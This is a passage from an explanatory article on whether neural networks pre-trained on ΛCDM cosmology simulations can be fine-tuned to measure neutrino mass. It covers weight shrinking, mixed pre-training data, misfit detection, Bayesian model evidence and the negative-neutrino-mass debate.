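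Shrinking also changes weights that were already right. Suppose another weight, perhaps one that helps to measure ns, is +1 and should stay there. Shrinking reduces it to 0.3 as well, and if fine-tuning closes half the gap, it ends at 0.65.

The next table shows how far the weights are from their correct values when fine-tuning begins. The last two columns give the straight-line distance for one wrong weight together with one or five right ones.

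| λ | Gap for the wrong weight | Gap for each right weight | Distance with one right weight | Distance with five right weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shrinking) | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 1.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.66 |
| 0 (full reset) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.25 |

With one right weight for every wrong one, shrinking the weights to 0.3 of their size (λ = 0.3) works better than either leaving them alone or erasing them. With five right weights for every wrong one, the same shrinking makes the starting point worse. The best λ, about 0.8, shortens the distance by only 9%. Distance is a rough guide because some weights change faster than others, but the trade-off would exist in a real network too.

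Shrinking would risk little with the marked power spectrum, but training from scratch is just as easy. With the ordinary spectrum, shrinking could lose the gains on ΛCDM parameters without fixing anything.

### Resetting only part of the network

Resetting only the weights that hold the wrong rule would be better. That is easy in the toy example, where a single weight holds that rule. In the real network, all six parameters share the same hidden layers, so there is no separate group of σ8 weights to reset.

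A common compromise is to give the last layer or layers new random weights and keep the earlier ones, hoping that the early layers contain more general knowledge. The results so far are not encouraging. When Ash and Adams shrank only the last layer, the loss of accuracy remained. The cosmology network without a dummy node, which began fine-tuning with random weights for its neutrino output, did worse than the main design.

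A network that has learned partly wrong physics does not always need a reset. In *SimpFlow*, a fluid dynamics study, Li and Xiao (2026) pre-trained a network to predict the flow around about 9,000 shapes of cars, airplanes and watercraft, using a simplified theory that leaves out viscosity and the separated wake behind an object. They then used ordinary fine-tuning to adjust all the weights on accurate simulations that include these effects. The pre-trained network had a lower error than one trained from scratch in all 24 comparisons, and it needed 35 to 68% fewer accurate simulations to reach the same error. The evidence is limited, though, because the network only predicts a flow and doesn't have to determine which of two parameters caused it.

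### Can a network train too long on the old physics?

If pre-training teaches a wrong rule, a shorter pre-training might teach it less firmly. Research on language models seems at first to support this. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pre-training. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored about 3% lower on a test of following instructions and 2% lower on a test of reasoning than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. The drop did not appear in a model with seven billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

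To find the cause, they added random noise to the weights of smaller models. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning also disturbs the weights, and eventually the extra damage outweighs the benefit of more pre-training.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) think the amount of training is only part of the explanation. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pre-training, which lets a model settle where even small changes to its weights sharply increase its error. In one model, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at exactly the point where the developers had begun to lower the rate. They acknowledge that this evidence is partly correlational.

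These language models lose old abilities too easily, while the neutrino network keeps an old rule for too long. Remedies for forgetting could therefore make the neutrino network's problem worse. For example, Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning with the lowest learning rate that still gives good results on the new task, but a low rate may be one reason the neutrino network is slow to correct its rule. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) presents ways to make a model less sensitive to later updates, which is useful only if its old knowledge is worth keeping.

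Loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn new tasks, is a closer match. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests when this begins by training models on a repeating cycle of languages and then measuring how well they learn Vietnamese. But with enough neutrino simulations, the pre-trained neutrino network does about as well as one trained from scratch. It can evidently still learn, so its difficulty seems to come from one particular rule.

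*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes nine versions of a model pre-trained with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. At each learning rate, more weight decay gave better results after fine-tuning, and the best model before fine-tuning was not always the best afterward. This finding may also be useful in cosmology, where a group could fine-tune several pre-trained networks and compare their errors on neutrino mass, instead of choosing the one with the lowest ΛCDM error.

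The cosmology results show no sign that too much pre-training caused the harm. In the tests where pre-training helped, pre-training on 22,000 simulations helped more than pre-training on 2,000. Yamamoto and Bayer also found that pre-training on 10,000 of their more accurate approximate simulations gave a better final result than training only on full simulations, however many of those they used, up to 700. Neither result rules out a problem specific to σ8 and the marked spectrum. But stopping pre-training early would also leave the other parameters less well learned, much as shrinking does. It might not remove the harm either, since Ash and Adams found that just a few passes through the first half of their photographs reduced later accuracy.

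### Pre-training on universes with and without neutrino mass

Researchers could choose pre-training data that break the rule σ = s from the start, instead of correcting the rule later. In the toy example, any universe with massive neutrinos breaks the rule, because σ = s underestimates its σ.

A short calculation shows how many such universes might be needed. Suppose the weights on s and l must add up to 1, so that the rule stays correct without neutrinos, and suppose l has a random error of 0.05. Let a fraction f of the universes have masses spread evenly between 0 and 1 eV, while the rest have massless neutrinos. The weight on l with the lowest mean squared error is then

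b = 0.2E / (0.16E + 0.0025), where E = f/3

and the weight on s is 1 − b. With no massive neutrinos, this gives the old weight of +1. If 1% of the universes have them, the weight falls to 0.78, at 10% it is 0.15, and at 50% it is −0.14. A minority of universes with neutrinos could therefore remove most of the wrong rule before fine-tuning begins. The exact percentages depend on the toy's numbers and would differ for a real spectrum.

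The obvious drawback is that 10% of 22,000 simulations is 2,200, more than the whole neutrino set contains. Running them all as full simulations would cancel the savings. Approximate simulations could be good enough, because fine-tuning would correct their errors. Yamamoto and Bayer used some that took about one CPU-hour each, though these covered a much smaller volume than Quijote's and had massless neutrinos. Orjuela-Quintana and colleagues cite earlier work in which approximate simulations included both modified gravity and massive neutrinos. Those simulations reproduced the power spectrum of cold dark matter to about 1% up to wavenumbers of 0.5 to 0.7 h per megaparsec, and the transfer-learning study only goes up to 0.5.

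Another option is to keep using ΛCDM simulations during fine-tuning. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that long pre-training harms language models less if developers mix some of the old data into fine-tuning, or shift gradually from the old training goal to the new one. In cosmology, the old data could also help train the neutrino output, because every ΛCDM simulation has a known neutrino mass of zero.

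The proportions of the two datasets matter, however, because a network's estimates lean toward the average of its training data when the evidence is weak. If it trained on 22,000 simulated universes with massless neutrinos and 1,400 from the neutrino set, the average mass would be about 0.03 eV, compared with about 0.5 eV in the neutrino set alone. The network would then tend to underestimate the mass of heavy neutrinos. To counter this, the researchers could count errors on the neutrino simulations more heavily, or end with a round of training on those simulations alone.

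Several groups are already building foundation models for physics by pre-training networks on varied data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. *Cross-Domain Transfer with Particle Physics Foundation Models* (Krzmanc, Nachman and colleagues, 2026) takes a model trained on simulated and real high-energy particle collisions and adapts it to an experiment that studies neutrinos striking atomic nuclei at much lower energies. The adapted model consistently did better than similarly sized networks trained from scratch with the same amount of computing. *OmniCosmos* (2025) applies a model from the same family to cosmology.

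Programs that simulate how the first stars and galaxies changed the universe's hydrogen can differ by at least 10% in their results. *Cross-simulator transfer with foundation model summaries* (2026) takes a different approach to this related problem, using self-supervised pre-training, in which a network learns patterns in the data without being given the parameters. A network that has never received a value for σ8 cannot link small-scale power to it. But if it trained only on ΛCDM, it could still learn to discard the subtle differences that reveal neutrinos.

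Pre-training on a variety of physics does not guarantee better results. Farazpay and Bora (2026), in *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, pre-trained networks on four kinds of equation, including ones for heat and waves, and then fine-tuned them on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. With 16 examples of the new equation, the pre-trained network had an error of 0.186, about twice the 0.094 of a network trained from scratch. Pre-training on a random smooth transformation with no physical meaning made little difference. The pre-training mixture did not include Burgers' equation, and Farazpay and Bora caution that a more diverse mixture might behave differently. For neutrinos, it seems safer to include massive neutrinos in pre-training than to hope that other kinds of new physics will prepare the network for them.

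### A network that handled neutrinos without training on them

Orjuela-Quintana and colleagues built MG-NECOLA, a neural network that improves approximate simulations of modified gravity. It seems to be evidence against the idea that a network must be trained on simulations with massive neutrinos. The researchers trained it on pairs of simulations, one approximate and one full, with the same initial conditions. All the simulations had massless neutrinos and the same five ΛCDM parameters.

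They then tested it on universes with ordinary gravity and massive neutrinos. The next table compares its results with full simulations, up to a wavenumber of about 1 h per megaparsec. The errors shown are in the strength of the density variations, and the errors in the power spectrum are about twice as large.

| Summed neutrino mass | Error in the density variations |
|---|---|
| 0 | Under 1% |
| 0.1 eV | Under 1% |
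| 0.2 eV | Under 2% |
| 0.4 eV | Under 4% |

MG-NECOLA was trained only on universes in which modified gravity strengthens clumping, yet it did not wrongly strengthen the clumping here. But its input, an approximate simulation of the universe in question, already contains much of the neutrinos' effect, so the network did not have to infer that effect. It calculates only how far each particle should move from its approximate position to match the full simulation. Even with no correction, the result would be a reasonable universe. A network that infers neutrino mass has no such starting point and can only predict the middle of the range.

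The corrections also depend mostly on how matter is arranged nearby. Orjuela-Quintana and colleagues think the network learned to respond to local density, which would explain why it works in unfamiliar universes. A dense clump may need much the same correction whether its surroundings have a high σ8 and heavy neutrinos or a lower σ8 and light ones. Degeneracy therefore makes this task easier, because two universes that look alike can receive the same correction, but it is the main obstacle to inference, where the network must tell them apart.

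MG-NECOLA, the network that makes corrections, also gets far more information from each simulation. It learns from the displacement of each of 134 million particles, and 70 pairs were enough to train it. The inference network receives 79 numbers per simulation and one correct value for each parameter.

An error of a few percent may be acceptable in a simulated universe but too large for measuring neutrino mass. In the toy universe with a mass of 0.4 eV, s is 0.6 and l is 0.76. If s were 4% too high, the correct rule would give a mass of 0.34 eV. The toy exaggerates the effect of neutrinos, so the same error would matter more in a real measurement.

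MG-NECOLA could still help to produce a mixture for pre-training, since it makes a simulation about 1,500 times faster than the full method, but its limits would restrict that mixture. In two test universes that combined modified gravity with neutrino masses of 0.27 and 0.62 eV, the approximate simulations lost so much small-scale power that the network could restore only part of it. Orjuela-Quintana and colleagues mainly blame the high neutrino masses, and most universes in the study's neutrino set have masses of at least 0.27 eV.

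## Could a retrained network find physics that nobody has simulated?

A retrained network cannot find unsimulated physics on its own. Fine-tuning needs simulations that already contain the new ingredient, so the network learns to measure an effect that somebody has programmed. Other methods can detect a mismatch between data and simulations without a list of alternative models, but they don't identify the cause. They can also miss new physics whose effects look like a change in an ordinary parameter.

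### What does a network do without an output for the new physics?

A network trained only on ΛCDM has to describe every universe with the same five parameters, even one with massive neutrinos. The networks that Krishnaraj and colleagues trained also keep each estimate within the training range, so an input of 79 random numbers would still produce a σ8 between 0.6 and 1.0.

In the toy example, small-scale power is s = σ − 0.5m and large-scale power is l = σ − 0.1m, so a universe with σ = 0.9 and m = 0.4 has s = 0.7 and l = 0.86. A network trained without neutrinos uses the rule σ = s and gives 0.7. This output leaves out the 0.16 gap between s and l, which should be equal without neutrinos. If l has a random error of 0.05 and s has almost none, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about one in 700 universes without neutrinos.

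Misfit tests are meant to detect contradictions like this one. Someone who fits a formula can compare its best-fitting prediction with the data. A network that outputs only parameters makes no such prediction, but its users can run new simulations with those parameters and check whether the simulated spectra match the observed ones.

The test works in this example because the neutrinos are heavy. At 0.06 eV, close to the minimum that laboratory experiments allow, the gap would be 0.024, which is half the random error and too small to notice.

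### Can software spot data unlike its training set?

*FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition on this problem. Competitors receive 25,856 simulated weak-lensing maps, 256 for each of 101 ΛCDM universes. The maps imitate a survey by the Hyper Suprime-Cam, a camera on a telescope in Hawaii. They vary in Ωm, σ8, the effects of black holes and star formation on gas, and errors in galaxy distances.

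Some of the test maps follow different physical assumptions. Competitors see no examples of these maps beforehand and don't know what has changed. They must score every test map on how unusual it looks.

The organizers then calculate what share of the unusual maps a method catches, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 5%. They published results for three simple methods.

| Method | What makes a map look unusual | Average share caught |
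|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | Its spectrum fits even the best ΛCDM universe poorly | 21% |
| Autoencoder | A network that compresses the map to eight numbers rebuilds it unusually badly or well | 13% |
| Image network | The network's estimates of two parameters fit even the best ΛCDM universe poorly | 11% |
| Random scores | Nothing | 1% |

The image network came last of the three, although it was much better than the power spectrum at measuring parameters from ordinary maps. It probably came last because it reduces each map to two numbers, and some pair of ΛCDM parameters nearly always matches them. The reduction discards the information that could have revealed the problem. A network that reduces 79 numbers to five ΛCDM parameters has the same weakness.

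Better methods are possible. In *Beyond AI as Assistants*, Xu and Borrett (2026) used a language model to write detection programs, test them and revise the most promising ones. The score on this benchmark rose as the search continued. The same paper describes AI agents that were given real maps of the microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, to explore without a set goal. The agents found patterns that differed between pairs of frequency channels. Xu and Borrett say these results should be treated with great caution because the telescope team's analysis includes far more checks. Such agents could propose an explanation for a misfit, which a parameter-estimating network cannot do.

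A map may look unusual because the simulations are wrong rather than because it contains new physics. The review *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) describes networks that measured parameters correctly in one set of simulations but failed on others because they had learned quirks of the simulation code.

### Can a test show where the simulations go wrong?

Akhmetzhanova, Cuesta-Lazaro and Mishra-Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows*, designed a test that also shows the scales at which a misfit appears. They used three sets of CAMELS simulations, which model stars, black holes and gas in different ways. They trained their networks on one set, Astrid, and used the other two, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, as stand-ins for the real universe.

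The first network compresses each map into 40 numbers useful for measuring the parameters. A second network learns which combinations of these numbers are common among Astrid maps. If a new map gives a very unlikely combination, the Astrid simulations may lack something important. The researchers repeated the test with the maps blurred by different amounts.

They ranked the probability of each map against those of Astrid maps. Maps that resemble Astrid's should rank at about the 50th percentile on average. In maps of all matter, SIMBA's average fell from above 50 with strong blurring to about 20 with the finest detail, while IllustrisTNG's stayed near 45. In maps of gas, both averages fell below 20. An average of 20 shows that a set of maps clearly differs from Astrid's, but a rank of 20 would not be enough to reject an individual map.

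The alarm was useful because the networks' stated margins of error for Ωm and σ8 generally became less reliable as the maps became more unusual. But it was a poor guide to the size of the problem. IllustrisTNG's gas maps looked less unusual than SIMBA's, yet they gave more biased parameter estimates.

The choice of 40 numbers is a compromise. Akhmetzhanova and colleagues wanted a test that ignores differences that don't affect the parameters, which makes sense for checking a measurement, but someone looking for new physics might want to see those differences too.

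They also point out a limit of every test of this kind. If two physical effects are degenerate, meaning they change the data in the same way, data containing one will look normal to a network trained only on the other. The network can then give wrong parameters with no sign of a problem. In their example, black holes and exploding stars push gas around, and the effect can look like a change in σ8. The best protection is to combine measurements that respond differently to the two effects.

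### Can cosmologists compare whole models instead?

In Bayesian statistics, the evidence for a model measures how well it predicted the data before anyone adjusted its parameters:

p(x | M) = ∫ p(x | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

Here x is the data, M is the model and θ are its parameters. The integral averages the probability of the data over all the parameter values the model allows. A model with an extra parameter can predict a wider variety of data, so it assigns less probability to each possibility. It scores higher than the simpler model only if the extra parameter improves the fit enough to make up for this.

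The evidence is hard to calculate, especially when there is no formula for the probability of the data. Lehman, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ENFR*, trained neural networks to estimate the evidence from simulated data. They tried the method on real DESI galaxy survey measurements of a characteristic distance between galaxies, left behind by sound waves in the early universe. The apparent size of this distance at different distances from Earth shows how fast space has expanded.

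The researchers first tested ΛCDM without choosing a rival model. Of 1,000 data sets simulated with ΛCDM, 46% had lower evidence than the real DESI data, so the DESI measurements look quite normal for ΛCDM. The researchers then made up data from a universe with very unusual dark energy. None of the 1,000 ΛCDM data sets had lower evidence than these data, so the test correctly showed that ΛCDM did not fit.

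They also compared ΛCDM with four named alternatives. The next table shows their results for the DESI data as odds, assuming each model was equally likely beforehand.

| Addition to ΛCDM | Log of the evidence ratio | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrino mass as a free parameter | +0.06 | Even |
| Dark energy that changes over time | −1.40 | 4 to 1 for ΛCDM |
| Curved space | −1.65 | 5 to 1 for ΛCDM |
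| Dark energy with a different but constant pressure ratio | −1.94 | 7 to 1 for ΛCDM |

These odds also depend on the range allowed for each extra parameter, and a wider range usually lowers the evidence for the larger model. The even odds for neutrino mass don't count against massive neutrinos. If changing the mass had no effect on these measurements, the two models would predict the data equally well and the odds would be exactly even.

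The networks needed about 100,000 simulated data sets for each model, which is feasible here because formulas can generate the measurements. Running 100,000 simulations like Quijote's would take about 50 million processor hours. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that so many simulations are impractical in many fields, though their correction to the first network's estimate helps most when simulations are scarce.

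### How can a degeneracy fool these tests?

The toy universe with σ = 0.9 and m = 0.4 eV illustrates this numerically. As before, suppose σ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0, and m anywhere from 0 to 1 eV.

If the data contain only s = 0.7, a misfit test can't detect the neutrino mass, because a universe with σ = 0.7 and massless neutrinos gives exactly the same value and is not unusual. The evidence even favors massless neutrinos, although the true mass is 0.4 eV. The probability density at s = 0.7 is 1/0.4 = 2.5 in the model with massless neutrinos. It falls to 1.5 in the model with massive neutrinos, because s can take a wider range of values. The odds are therefore about 1.7 to 1 for the massless model.

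Adding l, with the same random error of 0.05, changes the odds to about 50 to 1 in favor of massive neutrinos. The method of comparison is the same, so the change comes from the better data. A more powerful network would not have helped with s alone.

### Why do current data point to a negative neutrino mass?

Cosmologists face a related problem with real data. *Negative neutrino mass or negative dark energy?* (Kıbrıs, Elbers and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard analyses that assume ΛCDM give upper limits on the summed neutrino mass of 0.04 to 0.06 eV, around or below the laboratory minimum of 0.059 eV. If cosmologists allow negative masses in their calculations, the best fit is negative.

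Nobody proposes that neutrinos really have negative mass. It is a way to find out which direction the data pull in when the calculation doesn't stop at zero. One method reverses the effects of a positive mass:

X(−m) = X(0) − [X(m) − X(0)]

X can be any quantity the model predicts. If a mass of 0.1 eV lowered X by 1%, a mass of −0.1 eV would raise X by 1%.

The negative neutrino mass result comes from a disagreement between measurements. In ΛCDM, DESI's distances fit best with a matter density of about 0.298, while the microwave background fits best with about 0.317. Lowering the matter density to match DESI's distances would make the predicted lensing of the microwave background weaker than observed. A negative neutrino mass helps with both problems because it reduces the total matter at late times and strengthens clumping.

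The most recent explanations change different parts of the model. Kıbrıs and colleagues tested several kinds of dark energy, including a cosmological constant that switches from negative to positive. In their fit, the switch happens when the universe is less than about 3 billion years old. Space expands more slowly before the switch and faster afterward, and the slower expansion gives matter more time to clump. In *Negative Masses and Spatial Curvature*, Pulido-Hernández and Cervantes-Cota (2026) instead let space be curved.

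| Model | Fitted neutrino mass | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| ΛCDM | −0.075 eV (+0.039, −0.053) | Kıbrıs and colleagues |
| Cosmological constant that changes sign | 0.055 ± 0.050 eV | Kıbrıs and colleagues |
| ΛCDM with curved space | −0.011 eV (+0.052, −0.050) | Pulido-Hernández and Cervantes-Cota |
| Curved space and changing dark energy | −0.07 ± 0.11 eV | Pulido-Hernández and Cervantes-Cota |

Both papers combine DESI's distance measurements with data from the microwave background and exploding stars, but their data sets differ. In the second paper, allowing curvature reduces the conflict with the laboratory minimum from 2.59 to 1.17 standard deviations. Also allowing dark energy to change reduces it to 1.13, but only because the uncertainty roughly doubles, as the fitted mass moves further from the laboratory minimum.

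The sign-changing cosmological constant is the only model in the first paper that brings the mass back above zero in the required way, but it does not have the strongest overall support of the models tested. The disagreement could also come from chance or from an undetected error in one of the measurements. The exploding-star data favor yet another matter density, above 0.35, which is a reason for caution about combining these data at all.

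This ambiguity has nothing to do with pre-training. Both groups used conventional programs that calculate a model's predictions and search for parameters that fit.

Another conventional analysis shows how a degeneracy can produce an apparent discovery. Beltrán Jiménez, Ichiki and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting observational constraints on coupled exponential quintessence with energy and momentum transfers*, studied a model in which dark energy and dark matter exchange energy and momentum. When the neutrino mass was fixed, data that included certain measurements of how strongly matter clumps seemed to favor an exchange of momentum. The evidence disappeared when the mass could vary. Earlier studies of simpler models had found that the signal remained when the neutrino mass varied, so researchers need to repeat this check for each model.

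A network fine-tuned on one of these alternatives could measure the neutrino mass within that model, but this would not show that the model is right. The design that Krishnaraj and colleagues used could also hide the present conflict, because its lowest possible estimate of the neutrino mass is 0.01 eV. Data that best fit a negative mass would produce a small positive estimate.

### How far is the study from real data?

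The study's data come from simulated cubes of matter. The cubes have no edges, because a particle that leaves through one side comes back through the opposite side. A real survey covers an irregular part of the sky, with gaps where bright stars or other problems prevent good measurements. Astronomers call the map of usable areas a mask. A mask mixes waves of different lengths in the power spectrum, and a network trained on complete cubes could mistake this mixing for a change in the universe.

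The cubes also give the true position of every particle. For most galaxies in a survey, astronomers work out the distance from how much the expansion of space has stretched the galaxy's light, but the galaxy's own motion also shifts that light and makes it appear slightly too near or too far. The study worked in "real space", which leaves out this distortion.

Each cube shows one moment in time, while a survey records distant galaxies as they were billions of years ago. The study's data would therefore be a poor way to choose between the proposed explanations of the neutrino dispute, which involve changes to how space expands over time.

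Galaxies and gas add further uncertainty. Energy from black holes spreads gas out and weakens small-scale clumping, much as massive neutrinos do. The maps that Dai and colleagues prepared include this effect, along with noise and a realistic survey area, so some of what a harder test would need already exists. A network pre-trained on such maps might learn to attribute a change caused by neutrinos to black holes.

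Bayer told Gizmodo that the group's next experiments will include survey masks, noise and uncertainty about how galaxies form. The October 2026 follow-up by Yamamoto and Bayer moved from approximate simulations to accurate ones and cut the total computing time for simulations by up to a factor of ten, even counting the pre-training simulations. It did not test whether a network could learn new physics.

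Success with one kind of transfer is weak evidence that another will work. In *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, Zhao and Ting (2026) found that many astronomy networks are designed like large pre-trained models, but clear demonstrations of transfer to new instruments, kinds of objects and tasks are still fairly rare.
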